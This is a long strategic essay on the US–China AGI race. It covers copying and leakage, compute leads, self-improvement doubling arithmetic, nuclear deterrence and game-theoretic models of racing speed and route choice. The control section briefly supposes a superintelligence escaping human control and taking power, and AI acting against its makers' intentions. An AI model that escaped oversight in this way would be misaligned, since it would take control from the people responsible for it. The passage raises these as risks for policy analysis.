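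Several kinds of leakage can erode the first mover's lead. A rival can steal a model or its training methods, or imitate ideas that researchers publish or take to a new employer. It can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Anyone can download an open model and build on it. Forethought finds it fairly convincing that countries which are behind could keep up by copying technology. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts similarly think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

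Copying also takes much less compute than discovery. If experiments take nine-tenths of a laboratory's research compute, a follower that already knows which ideas worked can avoid much of that use. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Chinese companies also use most of their research compute for experiments, so they do not seem to rely only on copying.

However, leaks do not give a rival more chips. A government that stole a model could run only as many copies as its data centres could support, and algorithms designed for very large training runs would be less useful to a country that could not carry them out. The leader could also prevent distillation and open release by keeping its best model private and using it only for research, though the model could still be stolen.

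It is hard to say how large the lead is now, because people use "the gap" for several quantities. A US–China gap in months usually measures how long a Chinese model takes to match an earlier American model's benchmark score. An open-model lag measures how long it takes before anyone can download a model with a matching score, and so how quickly a capability spreads to everyone. The two figures can overlap because some of the strongest open models are Chinese. Both compare released models, so neither measures how far apart the laboratories' private systems are, which would decide who started self-improvement first.

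Compute gives another estimate of the American lead. American firms control roughly seven times as much AI compute as Chinese firms. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and algorithmic efficiency improves three- to tenfold. Together, these rates would make up a sevenfold difference in about seven to ten months. This estimate assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms and divide their chips among laboratories in the same way. A Chinese laboratory that received an unusually large share could be closer.

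### What a four-month lead might be worth

Suppose, using simple, illustrative numbers, that AI capability doubles every four months and the leader is four months ahead, so its AI is twice as capable as its rival's. At month 0, the leader's AI becomes good enough to start a self-improvement loop, and its doubling time falls to one month. The rival's AI keeps doubling every four months until month 4, when it reaches the level the leader's AI had at month 0 and starts the same loop.

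In the table, 1 is the level at which the loop starts. The last two columns show what happens if leakage lets the rival start in month 2.

| Month | Leader | Rival | Ratio | Rival with leakage | Ratio with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

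By month 4 the leader has doubled its capability four times and is 16 times as capable as its rival. After that, both double every month and the ratio stays at 16. The leader is still four months ahead, but four months is now a much bigger difference in capability because AI is improving so quickly. Once both sides are growing at the same steady rate, the ratio is 2 raised to the power (lag ÷ doubling time).

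If leakage halves the lag to two months, the ratio falls from 16 to 4, because the leader has time for only two doublings before its rival starts.

If growth keeps accelerating, the ratio keeps rising past 16. Once capability doubles every half-month, a four-month lag equals eight doublings, or a ratio of 256, even though the rival is no further behind in time. Diminishing returns shrink the ratio. If the doubling time later stretches to eight months, the same lag gives a ratio of only 1.4. If both sides reach a ceiling, the rival eventually catches up.

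Having more chips could also widen the leader's lead without continuing acceleration. If the leader doubles every month and its rival, with fewer chips, doubles every two months, the ratio between them doubles every two months for as long as that difference lasts.

The size of a 16-fold lead depends on how capability is measured. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, each ECI point multiplies capability by about 2.7, so a ratio of 16 is a lead of less than three points. If "capability" instead means effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, the same ratio is a lead of about 18 points, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Neither unit measures military or economic power.

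### A capability lead becomes decisive power

As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the usual reasoning, many AGI systems working together could greatly speed up economic growth and technological progress, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would then become military superiority. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose forecasts have reportedly been influential in Washington, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage."

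The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thinks that researchers have studied this step, from capability to power, less rigorously than the prospect of AGI itself. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes that CNAS (2026) featured in a September collection on China and AI, sets out mechanisms by which Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. The losses matter because the race argument usually treats AGI as a pure gain for its owner. Such a framework can help identify where capability might fail to become power, but it cannot establish how large a lead would be decisive.

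A rival with nuclear weapons is the hardest test of whether the first to start self-improvement would win. Such a state can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI would end this kind of deterrence. According to a commentary published by LawAI, this question matters more than who develops AGI. A power whose AGI could disable a rival's arsenal could threaten a nuclear strike without fearing retaliation. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large AI lead could make this possible, and notes that a successful first strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours.

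Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI might make such a strike possible by finding and destroying submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. An OpenAI paper on international security gives the example of AI making research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had been deployed, sensor science would already be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that submarine's service.

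That example shows how an entire generation of weapons could become vulnerable, but it doesn't show that only the leader would benefit. If research moved ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of ordinary progress. A lead of just over three years in submarine detection would be valuable, but it is much less than the century of progress in the OpenAI example. The leader would also have to build the sensors and put them in the sea before its rival developed similar ones or changed how it hid its submarines.

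Rendall and colleagues summarise an argument by the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The defender has an advantage because the attacker must find almost every weapon, while the defender needs only a few of them to survive. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* discusses proposals for AGI "wonder weapons", such as a cyberattack that disarms an enemy completely, or sensors that reveal everything on a battlefield. It suggests that war may offer fewer chances for genius to win a decisive victory than people expect.

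Even writers who take the danger seriously sometimes don't explain precisely how superintelligence would upset the balance of power. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes this criticism of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors. The 2025 paper says that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs, but its only explanation is the claim that AI capabilities generally favour the attacker.

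Defenders of the race argument can reply that a superintelligence might find methods nobody has thought of, and that AI could speed up factories as well as research. Both are possible, but the first cannot be tested in advance, and the second depends on kinds of progress that a software loop may not bring. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as coding and parts of mathematics. A country could then be far ahead in those fields but only slightly ahead in building submarines or the sensors to find them.

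AGI may also help weaker actors more than the leader. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive capabilities available to more people. If it mainly spread those capabilities, the first country to build AGI would face more threats without gaining control over its rivals.

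Economic dominance is the other possible route. RAND has studied when an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance and when it would bring only temporary gains. Forethought's scenario, in which one country produces nearly all the world's output, requires growth to keep accelerating for long enough, and copying to stay slow enough, for an early lead to compound. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) cites economic modelling in which AGI doubles global productivity within three years, if building it takes only 2,500 times as much computing as today's largest training runs. If everyone's productivity doubled, however, one country would not necessarily become dominant.

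### The leader keeps control

None of this would benefit the leading country if it could not control its own AI. AI companies usually answer that they will solve this problem before they build dangerous systems. They hope to make AI aligned, meaning that it acts as its designers or users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons why faster AI progress might help with alignment. Researchers would have more powerful systems to study, and those systems could do some of the alignment research.

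AI capabilities could advance faster than the means of controlling them. Anthropic says that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could place itself at the top of a new international hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped human control might take that position instead. In that case, the leading state would lose power along with everyone else.

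Anthropic's agents have succeeded at research on supervising stronger models, which is encouraging, but a laboratory in a hurry would need to know that its methods worked on the particular system it was about to build. A larger lead would give it more time to check, which is one of the better arguments for wanting to be first. But the leader can't spend the same months on both safety and extending its lead. In the four-month example, if the leader stopped improving its AI for three months to test it before starting the loop, it would have time for only one doubling before its rival reached the starting level. The final ratio would be 2, the same relative lead it had before the loop began. If it skipped the tests to keep the ratio at 16, it would have to rely on control methods it had not checked.

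The first AI to improve itself would probably belong to a company, which its government may not be able to direct. A small group inside the company or the state might also use the AI to seize power, one of the dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss.

### Rivals cannot or will not interfere

The leader also needs time to turn its advantage into power before anyone stops it, but its rival might not notice what was happening. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* begins its discussion of the nuclear analogy's limits with the question of whether one great power can observe that another has crossed an important threshold. Unlike planes and missiles, AI is difficult to count, and tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate. A self-improvement loop could begin inside an ordinary data centre. If its owner gained power through economic growth alone, there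 might never be an obvious moment to respond.

Nuclear weapons also protect the leader. The risk of retaliation might deter a rival from bombing American data centres, for example.

The belief that AGI will be decisive gives a rival a strong reason to take risks. SLDinfo describes two cases. If AI brings gradual benefits, a country that is behind has little reason to attack, because war would hurt it more than falling somewhat further behind. If AI brings a sudden and decisive advantage, the weaker country must attack while it still can or accept permanent inferiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that preventive war is especially plausible when the leader cannot convincingly promise not to use AGI for domination.

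Bombing is the most extreme possibility, but a rival could also use cyberattacks or sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its system of deterrence on that threat. Poor visibility might encourage attacks as well as prevent them. A government that can't tell whether its rival is four months or four weeks from a decisive lead may decide that waiting is too dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

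A government's response to AGI may depend heavily on what its officials believe. In a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. The participants were advising only the US government, and people may act differently in a real crisis, but there is no obvious reason to expect Chinese officials with the same belief to be less aggressive.

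In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making a country's AI industry resilient enough to reduce the danger of conflict without disrupting technological progress. That could make interference less effective and therefore less tempting, but a government still could not assume that no one will interfere. Frelinger and Mueller also regard an all-out race based on the expectation of a lasting first-mover advantage as a serious danger to American security.

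### Which claims have evidence behind them

The claim about automated research has the most evidence. AI already speeds up parts of the work, but it is disputed whether the effect will become strong enough to sustain itself. On the available figures it probably has not yet, although one plausible change to the calculation reverses that result.

There is partial evidence that the leader could stay ahead. The United States has far more compute than China, and chips are harder for a thief to copy than models are. But ideas spread and are easier to copy than to discover, and none of the evidence shows that a lead would keep growing once both sides had the same self-improvement loop.

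The argument depends mostly on the remaining claims, which have little support. A lead of months would defeat a nuclear-armed rival only if weapons that do not exist were built and countermeasures failed. The claim about control rests largely on hopes for future research. The assumption that rivals will not interfere conflicts with the claim that AGI is decisive, because a rival that believed AGI was decisive would have strong reason to act.

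The evidence therefore justifies wanting an early lead, which could bring economic and military benefits even if it did not last. It does not show that whoever starts self-improvement first will win, or that finishing second would be catastrophic.

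## How a rival changes the speed and the route a state chooses

A state has to decide how hard to push for AGI before it knows what a lead would be worth, and so does its rival. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers models of how a rival's choices can affect both a state's speed and its technical route. In most of these models, a rival makes a state go faster. The effect on its route is less obvious, because a strong rival can give a weaker state good reason to try a different one.

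### A choice between two speeds

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, describe a deliberately simple model of speed. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. Four quantities determine how well each country does:

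- A is the value of having AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second, which comes from adopting the AGI that the other country developed.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first against an accelerating rival. It is less than one half.
- c is the expected harm from hurried development, such as an AGI that escapes control, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers. Both countries suffer it in full if either of them accelerates.

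Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first. A country's expected payoff is its chance of coming first times A, plus its chance of coming second times B, minus c if either country accelerates. The last two columns use the illustrative values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 51 |
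| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 35 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 19 |

Suppose first that the rival stays at the baseline pace. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The country also brings the harm c on itself and its rival. Accelerating is therefore worthwhile if

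(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Now suppose the rival accelerates. The country will suffer c whatever it does. By accelerating too, it raises its chance of being first from x to 0.5, the same gain as before, without suffering anything more. So accelerating is always the best reply to an accelerating rival.

With the illustrative values, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival holds back (66 rather than 60) or accelerates (50 rather than 34). The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back.

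If c is 25, a country whose rival holds back gets 60 by also holding back and 51 by accelerating, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is stable too, because a country that slowed down alone would fall from 35 to 19. This is a coordination game. Both countries prefer mutual restraint but need confidence in each other to reach it.

Given these payoffs, a country does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B) ÷ c. When c is 25, this threshold is 16 ÷ 25, or 64 percent. A government that believed restraint was best for everyone, but put the chance of its rival's restraint at 50 percent, would still accelerate. If c were 100, the threshold would fall to 16 percent.

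A smaller gap between the payoffs for finishing first and second would also help. If the country that finished second could expect 60 instead of 20, perhaps because the winner had promised to share the benefits, the gain from accelerating would fall to 0.2 × 40 = 8. Mutual restraint would then be stable even with c at 10.

### A rival that is already accelerating

Once the rival has accelerated, c makes no difference to a country's choice. Accelerating is better by 16 whether c is 10 or 10,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) develops this point into a theory of the AGI race.

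In Tan's model, each side chooses when to deploy an AGI that might cause a catastrophe. A company facing a risky investment that it can't undo often does well to wait until it knows more, but waiting doesn't protect a country from a catastrophe caused by its rival's AGI. Because the catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, its size cancels out when each compares moving first with moving second. Under the resulting conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", rational countries deploy even though the expected result is negative. This region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects that smaller AI disasters wouldn't slow the race, since the winner would still take everything.

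This does not contradict the finding that mutual restraint becomes stable when c is high, because the two models describe different moments. Abraham and colleagues model countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan assumes the race is under way and the rival will keep accelerating. Tan also assumes second place is worth roughly nothing, which is the least supported part of the race argument.

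The cancellation also depends on the assumption that one hurried country is as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues assume this too, and acknowledge that dropping it would change the game. Suppose the first country to accelerate causes a harm of 10 and the second adds another 20, because two hurried projects can have more accidents than one and a two-sided race is likelier to end in war. If both accelerate, each now gets 30, but a country that holds back while its rival accelerates still gets 34, so it does better to hold back. This is a game of chicken, in which each country would prefer that the other be the one to hold back.

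A government deciding how to respond to a racing rival needs to know how much danger its own acceleration would add. If one uncontrolled AGI anywhere would ruin everyone, and the rival is almost certain to build one, speeding up may add very little. If the main dangers are accidents and a panicked military response, it could add a lot.

### Income from ordinary AI

Governments can change their speed over time, so Abraham and colleagues divide the race into rounds in a second version of their model. The probability that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round is p. Until it arrives, both countries earn income from ordinary AI. A country earns C per round when both are at the baseline pace and F when it alone accelerates.

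If each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives, there will be p ÷ (1 − p) rounds of ordinary income on average. With p at 0.9, that means nine rounds. Mutual restraint is stable if the extra income from the slower course over all those rounds is greater than the net gain from accelerating. Per round, the condition is

(1 − p)/p × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, accelerating brought a gain of 16 and a loss of 10, for a net gain of 6. For that game, the table shows how much more the slower course must yield each round to make restraint stable.

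| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Average rounds before it arrives | Extra income needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 0.67 |
| 50 percent | 1 | 6 |
| 80 percent | 0.25 | 24 |

When AGI is probably distant, a small advantage in ordinary business can outweigh the appeal of reaching AGI first. A state could plausibly gain that advantage by not accelerating, if accelerating would take chips and engineers away from products that already make money. A country that earns most of its AI income by putting existing models into factories and offices has more to lose from accelerating.

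But the income could also favour acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues observed that a company with a better model can earn more and buy more chips. If accelerating brings in 2 more per round than holding back, C − F is −2. At a 10 percent chance of arrival, restraint then fails even when c is 25, the value at which it was stable in the single-round game. The effect of ordinary AI therefore depends on where a country's income comes from, because selling the best model rewards speed, while getting the most out of existing models may not.

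Countries that can change pace between rounds have another reason to hold back. Suppose that both stay at the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. If ordinary income is the same at any pace, mutual restraint is stable when

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving in a given round, the harm needed for stable restraint falls from 16 to 1.6. A country that breaks the arrangement is ahead for only one round, in which AGI probably won't arrive, but it faces the danger of a full race from then on. In the example with c at 10, restraint would last until the chance of AGI arriving in a single round rose above 62.5 percent.

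A round here is the time a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. If noticing takes three years, the rival can race alone for three years and may reach AGI in that time, so the threat of a response deters it much less. Abraham and colleagues therefore say that punishment can work only if countries can detect cheating. Restraint also requires that the countries not know which round will be the last. If both knew this in a prisoner's dilemma, each would accelerate in the last round. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

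Repeated play has the opposite effect in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper. In Root's first model, the United States and China each choose only once. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but sabotaging the other side is the best policy for each, so both do it. Root then adds possible "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and possible preemptive strikes, and each addition intensifies the competition. Under some conditions the two countries might cooperate to stop AGI from spreading, but only once the model includes accumulating risks, such as misuse and AI that acts against its makers' intentions.

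Repetition therefore helps produce restraint when a country that has fallen behind can still respond in the next round. But if a country could use its lead from one round to disarm its rival, there might be no next round, and the threat of a response would do little to restrain it.

### Countries that want different things

All of these models simplify a great deal, most importantly by assuming that there is one AGI, which both countries want equally. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that one country might value being first more than its rival does. They cite evidence that the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about using them widely.

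A less eager country might join a race that it would never have started. Suppose the first country has the values used so far, with c at 10, while the second values being first at only 50 and being second at 20. Accelerating would gain the second country 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than the harm of 10, so it would prefer both sides to hold back. But the first country accelerates anyway. The second now gets 25 if it accelerates and 19 if it doesn't, so it accelerates too.

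How strongly a rival pulls a country into the race depends on A − B, the difference in value between coming first and coming second. If a country values both equally, its rival's speed gives it no reason to hurry. An exploring state is by definition content to come second, so in this model it can stay calm while its rival races. The pull is also weaker than the single-round model suggests, because the model leaves out the money and talent needed to accelerate. If a crash programme used more than 6 worth of these, the second country would let its rival go ahead.

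The model also assumes that each country directs its companies, but both governments have often learned what their laboratories were doing only afterwards. It assumes that AGI will certainly arrive and that both governments agree on A, B and c, but each government acts on its own estimate, and the value of AGI depends partly on what a country does with it. CNAS points out that AGI would give a state extra power only if it could perform valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

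Nobody can measure these quantities, so the models can't establish whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. They are more useful for working out how a change in one quantity would affect a government's choices. For example, if a government became convinced that second place was tolerable, it would have less reason to move fast, even if its view of the dangers stayed the same.

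### A choice between two routes

The models of speed assume that countries know how to build AGI. A government that doesn't know how must also choose a technical route, and its rival's choice matters for a different reason.

Suppose exactly one of two routes leads to AGI, the software route with probability 0.75 or the embodied route with probability 0.25. The first country to reach AGI gets a prize worth 1 and the other gets nothing. If two equally strong countries take the same route and it works, each has an even chance of winning. A country alone on the right route is certain to win.

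| A country's expected prize | Rival on software | Rival on embodied |
|---|---|---|
| Country on software | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Country on embodied | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Software is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore choose it, each with an expected payoff of 0.375, because switching to the embodied route would lower that to 0.25. But the probability that either reaches AGI is then only 0.75, whereas one of them would be certain to succeed if they took different routes. Competition leads both countries to pursue the same route and leave the other unexplored.

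The result changes if one country is weaker. A country that would win only 20 percent of contests on the software route, perhaps because it has fewer chips, can expect 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 there. It can expect 0.25 if it is alone on the embodied route, so it switches, and the two countries then cover both routes. The stronger country also gains, from 0.60 to 0.75, because it no longer has a competitor on software.

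With these odds, the weaker country switches whenever its chance of winning on software is below one third. The 20 percent figure is only an illustration, but American firms have about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese firms. If compute alone decided the software contest, a weaker state with that disadvantage would have even more reason to switch.

A state can therefore choose the embodied route even if it believes software is three times as likely to work. Many Chinese researchers argue that intelligence needs a body, but weakness in chips would lead to the same choice as that belief, so the choice alone doesn't show what a state's scientists think.

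Equal rivals also take different routes if the routes have similar enough odds of success. If the odds are 0.6 for software and 0.4 for embodied AI, a country sharing the software route expects 0.3, but would expect 0.4 alone on the embodied route. But each would prefer the other to move, because the country left on software expects 0.6. If neither can see the other's choice and both choose at random in the best available proportions, each picks software 80 percent of the time. They end up on the same route in 68 percent of cases, and the overall chance of reaching AGI is 0.72.

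A country is more willing to take the less promising route if coming second still earns part of the prize. With A at 100 and B at 20, as in the speed example, two equal countries that share the software route at the original odds each expect 45. A country that switched to the embodied route would expect 40, so both still choose software, but by a smaller margin. Once second place is worth more than a third of first place, a country whose rival is on software does better on the embodied route. It gives up some chance of winning to make it more likely that someone succeeds. A state that doesn't need to be first therefore has more reason to spread the search across several routes.

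A strong country can make the embodied route less attractive to a weaker rival by working on both that route and software. If the weaker country would then win only half of the contests on the embodied route, its expected prize there would fall to 0.125, less than the 0.15 it could get by returning to software. This assumes that the stronger country can fund a second route without reducing its chance of winning on the first.

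Real routes are less separate than this. Andrew Yao expects large models to remain the foundation for robots, in which case progress in software would help both routes. Both routes might also work, but software might work sooner. A country on the embodied route would then win only if software failed, though the weaker country might still prefer that route. If embodied AI succeeded in 90 percent of the cases where software failed, the embodied route would be worth 0.225 to the weaker country, still more than 0.15.

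### What economists know about rival researchers

Economists have studied similar choices among companies. The closest match to the route example is *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), which describes two competitors with fixed research budgets who repeatedly choose between two paths. If they take the same path, they succeed or fail together. In the paper's example, two laboratories are looking for a better superconductor. If both try the same ceramic, it works for both or for neither, because the result depends on the material.

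A competitor that is well ahead has more to lose from being caught than to gain from extending its lead. It wants both to take the same path, so that the gap between them stays the same. The laggard wants to take a different path, because it can catch up only if it succeeds where the leader fails. If one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more often, while the laggard tends to take the worse path to be different, so on average the leader gets further ahead. If one path is much better, both take it, as both countries did when they chose software at odds of 0.75 to 0.25.

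Switching routes has a drawback that the simple route example leaves out. It improves a weaker state's chance of an upset but may make its usual position worse. The switch also gives the leader a reason to copy the weaker state's research, even when the leader's own approach looks better. Cabral compares this to a two-boat sailing race, in which the leading boat covers the other by following its moves.

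Other models show a similar difference in willingness to take risks. In *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003), under certain conditions, the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Cabral and Anderson, in *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, find that patient competitors play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. The paper also gives a condition under which both take risks while the contest is close, so that one soon becomes dominant. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* likewise concludes that a follower is more likely to take a riskier path. In that model, the leader invests more than the follower, and competition intensifies in the later stages.

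These are mathematical results about idealised companies. Governments have other reasons for choosing a route, such as a need for factory robots or pressure from a domestic industry, and those reasons might easily outweigh the strategic ones.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) show in *On the Direction of Innovation* that competition draws too many researchers to the most rewarding problems. Suppose that one problem is worth 10 and another is worth 6. A researcher working alone has a 50 percent chance of solving either one, and if two work on the same problem, the chance that it gets solved is 75 percent. If both work on the better problem, each expects 3.75. Moving to the other problem would bring only 3, so neither moves. Yet their combined expected reward would rise from 7.5 to 8 if one of them moved, because part of what each earns on the better problem comes from reducing the other's chance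 of winning.

Hopenhayn and Squintani treat competing approaches to the same invention as a separate subject, so their result has little bearing on the choice between software and robots. It applies better to the choice between AGI and nearer uses of AI. If AGI looks like the richest prize, laboratories may put too much effort into it and neglect problems where extra effort would be worth more. They may also pursue it too early, because a single planner could leave a valuable problem for later, but a competitor expects someone else to solve it first. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidizing less profitable or less feasible lines of research, which is a reason for a government to explore even when its companies are racing.

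Competition can also push research toward whatever is easiest. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms race to make easy but less valuable discoveries. Patents and prizes may fail to correct this, because an effective policy would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Software research seems especially prone to this problem because its tests are quick and cheap. A laboratory under pressure may choose a small improvement it can measure this week over a slow robotics experiment that might matter more.

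Some analysts want the United States to keep more routes to AGI open so that it can win the race. *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank AEI, summarises RAND's report *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence*. RAND's researchers doubted that ever larger language models would lead to AGI. They pointed to models that made confident errors and failed when someone reworded a simple problem, and to limited supplies of energy and good training text. For the race with China, they recommended a portfolio that would add other technologies to language models, including computing inspired by the brain and neural networks with physics built in.

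Language models have become much better since that report appeared in April 2025, which weakens its technical objections. The portfolio argument still holds as long as some doubt remains. In the route example, a country with no rival on the software route would raise its chance of success from 0.75 to 1 by adding the embodied route. Whether that increase is worth the money depends on how much the second route costs and how badly the country wants to win.

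### A third government

A smaller power's choice is harder to predict because, as Cabral warns, the two-player result may not hold with more competitors. In a sailing race with many boats, the leader can't match every rival's moves, and the best strategy becomes much more complicated.

The reasoning behind the route example still gives a rough prediction. Suppose a third country would win 5 percent of contests on the software route and 10 percent on the embodied one. Its expected prize is 0.0375 on the first and 0.025 on the second. If a serious programme costs the equivalent of 0.05, neither route is worth attempting. The country would do better to wait and adopt what others build, unless it has an unusual strength. If a strong robotics industry let it win 40 percent of contests on the embodied route, its expected prize there would be 0.10, and joining the race would make sense.

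RAND Europe (2025) describes AGI as having moved from speculation to the centre of political and strategic debate. Some people in Europe advocate waiting. Abraham and colleagues discuss whether followers could do better than leaders, and cite an essay by Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo that proposes that Europe act as a "smart second mover". But a newsletter essay is not government policy, and it can't show whether the prediction is right. A fair test would need a government that has declared AGI as a goal in its own documents, and evidence of which routes it funds and how strong it is in each.

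### The runway, or when exploring turns into racing

A country can explore for years and then start to race within months, even if its values haven't changed. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) explain this shift by arguing that AGI research may reach a "runway", a point at which the main theoretical problems have been solved and a huge engineering project could finish the work within a few years. Progress would then depend mainly on money rather than new ideas.

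Levin and Maas use the atomic bomb as an example. Even if the United States had spent 40 percent of its national income on nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide the problem into parts. By 1942 scientists had identified separate tasks, such as enriching uranium and producing plutonium, and thousands of people could work on them at once. Levin and Maas call this capacity for parallel work the "surface area" of a problem. The larger it is, the more a government can speed up progress by spending money.

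Whether a country gains by accelerating depends on the runway left before AGI. If extra spending makes little difference to who gets there first, a country at the baseline pace might still have a 45 percent chance against an accelerating rival. With A at 100 and B at 20, accelerating gains only 0.05 × 80 = 4, so a harm of 10 is enough to make restraint stable. Once money can buy the remaining progress, the slower country's chance might fall to 20 percent. With the same prize and harm, accelerating then gains 0.3 × 80 = 24, and both countries race. AGI is also more likely to arrive in any given round, which leaves less time for ordinary income or the threat of a response to encourage restraint.

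If success on the software route comes to look like a matter of engineering, governments will have more confidence in that route, which can also change the route they choose. Two equal rivals who would take different routes when software has a 60 percent chance of being the right one will both choose software when that chance is 75 percent. A weaker country that would win only 20 percent of software contests returns to software only when the chance rises above about 83 percent. A government with enough money may still pursue several methods at once, as the United States did in 1942.

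The belief that a sprint could reach AGI may be enough to start a race. Levin and Maas expect governments to reason that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side", and to begin immediately in case the rival already has. But governments could misjudge how close AGI is. The US military research agency DARPA did, and between 1983 and 1993 it spent about $100 million a year on what people would now call AGI.

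Levin and Maas propose six kinds of evidence that the runway has been reached:

- Researchers can divide AGI into well-defined problems.
- They can predict how much improvement a given amount of data or computing will bring.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare scientific talent.
- Teams can try several approaches to each obstacle at the same time.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Well-informed companies and governments suddenly change how they behave.

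The software route does fairly well on this list because its experiments are usually fast and it depends heavily on chips. The embodied route does worse, since Levin and Maas mention lengthy training in the physical world as something money can't easily speed up. Neither route yet has a complete set of well-defined problems, and people who can't agree on what AGI is will struggle to list the steps toward it.

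Spending is an ambiguous sign of whether the field has reached the runway. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it probably had not, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. They estimated that a project on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost the United States about $80 billion a year, a sum "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". Microsoft alone spent roughly that much on AI in 2025. Investors might see a runway, or they might expect to recover the money from ordinary AI products.

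Some of the money is going to people who think important ideas are still missing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes efforts to build AI that can learn from a small amount of experience. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has spent decades arguing for designs loosely based on the brain, which he expects to learn more effectively than even the largest language models. If he is right, a government that spent ten times as much on existing methods would not reach AGI any sooner.

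Levin and Maas also consider the possibility that there might never be a runway, because one unexpected discovery could suddenly turn existing technology into AGI. In that case, a crash programme would be of little use before the discovery, and a government would have more reason to support many lines of research than to rush one.

Even a clear runway doesn't make racing inevitable. Levin and Maas expect a prisoner's dilemma because they assume that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. If first place were worth only 20 more than second, accelerating in the runway example would gain 0.3 × 20 = 6, less than the harm of 10. Two governments that believed this and trusted each other enough could proceed slowly even if they knew how to build AGI.

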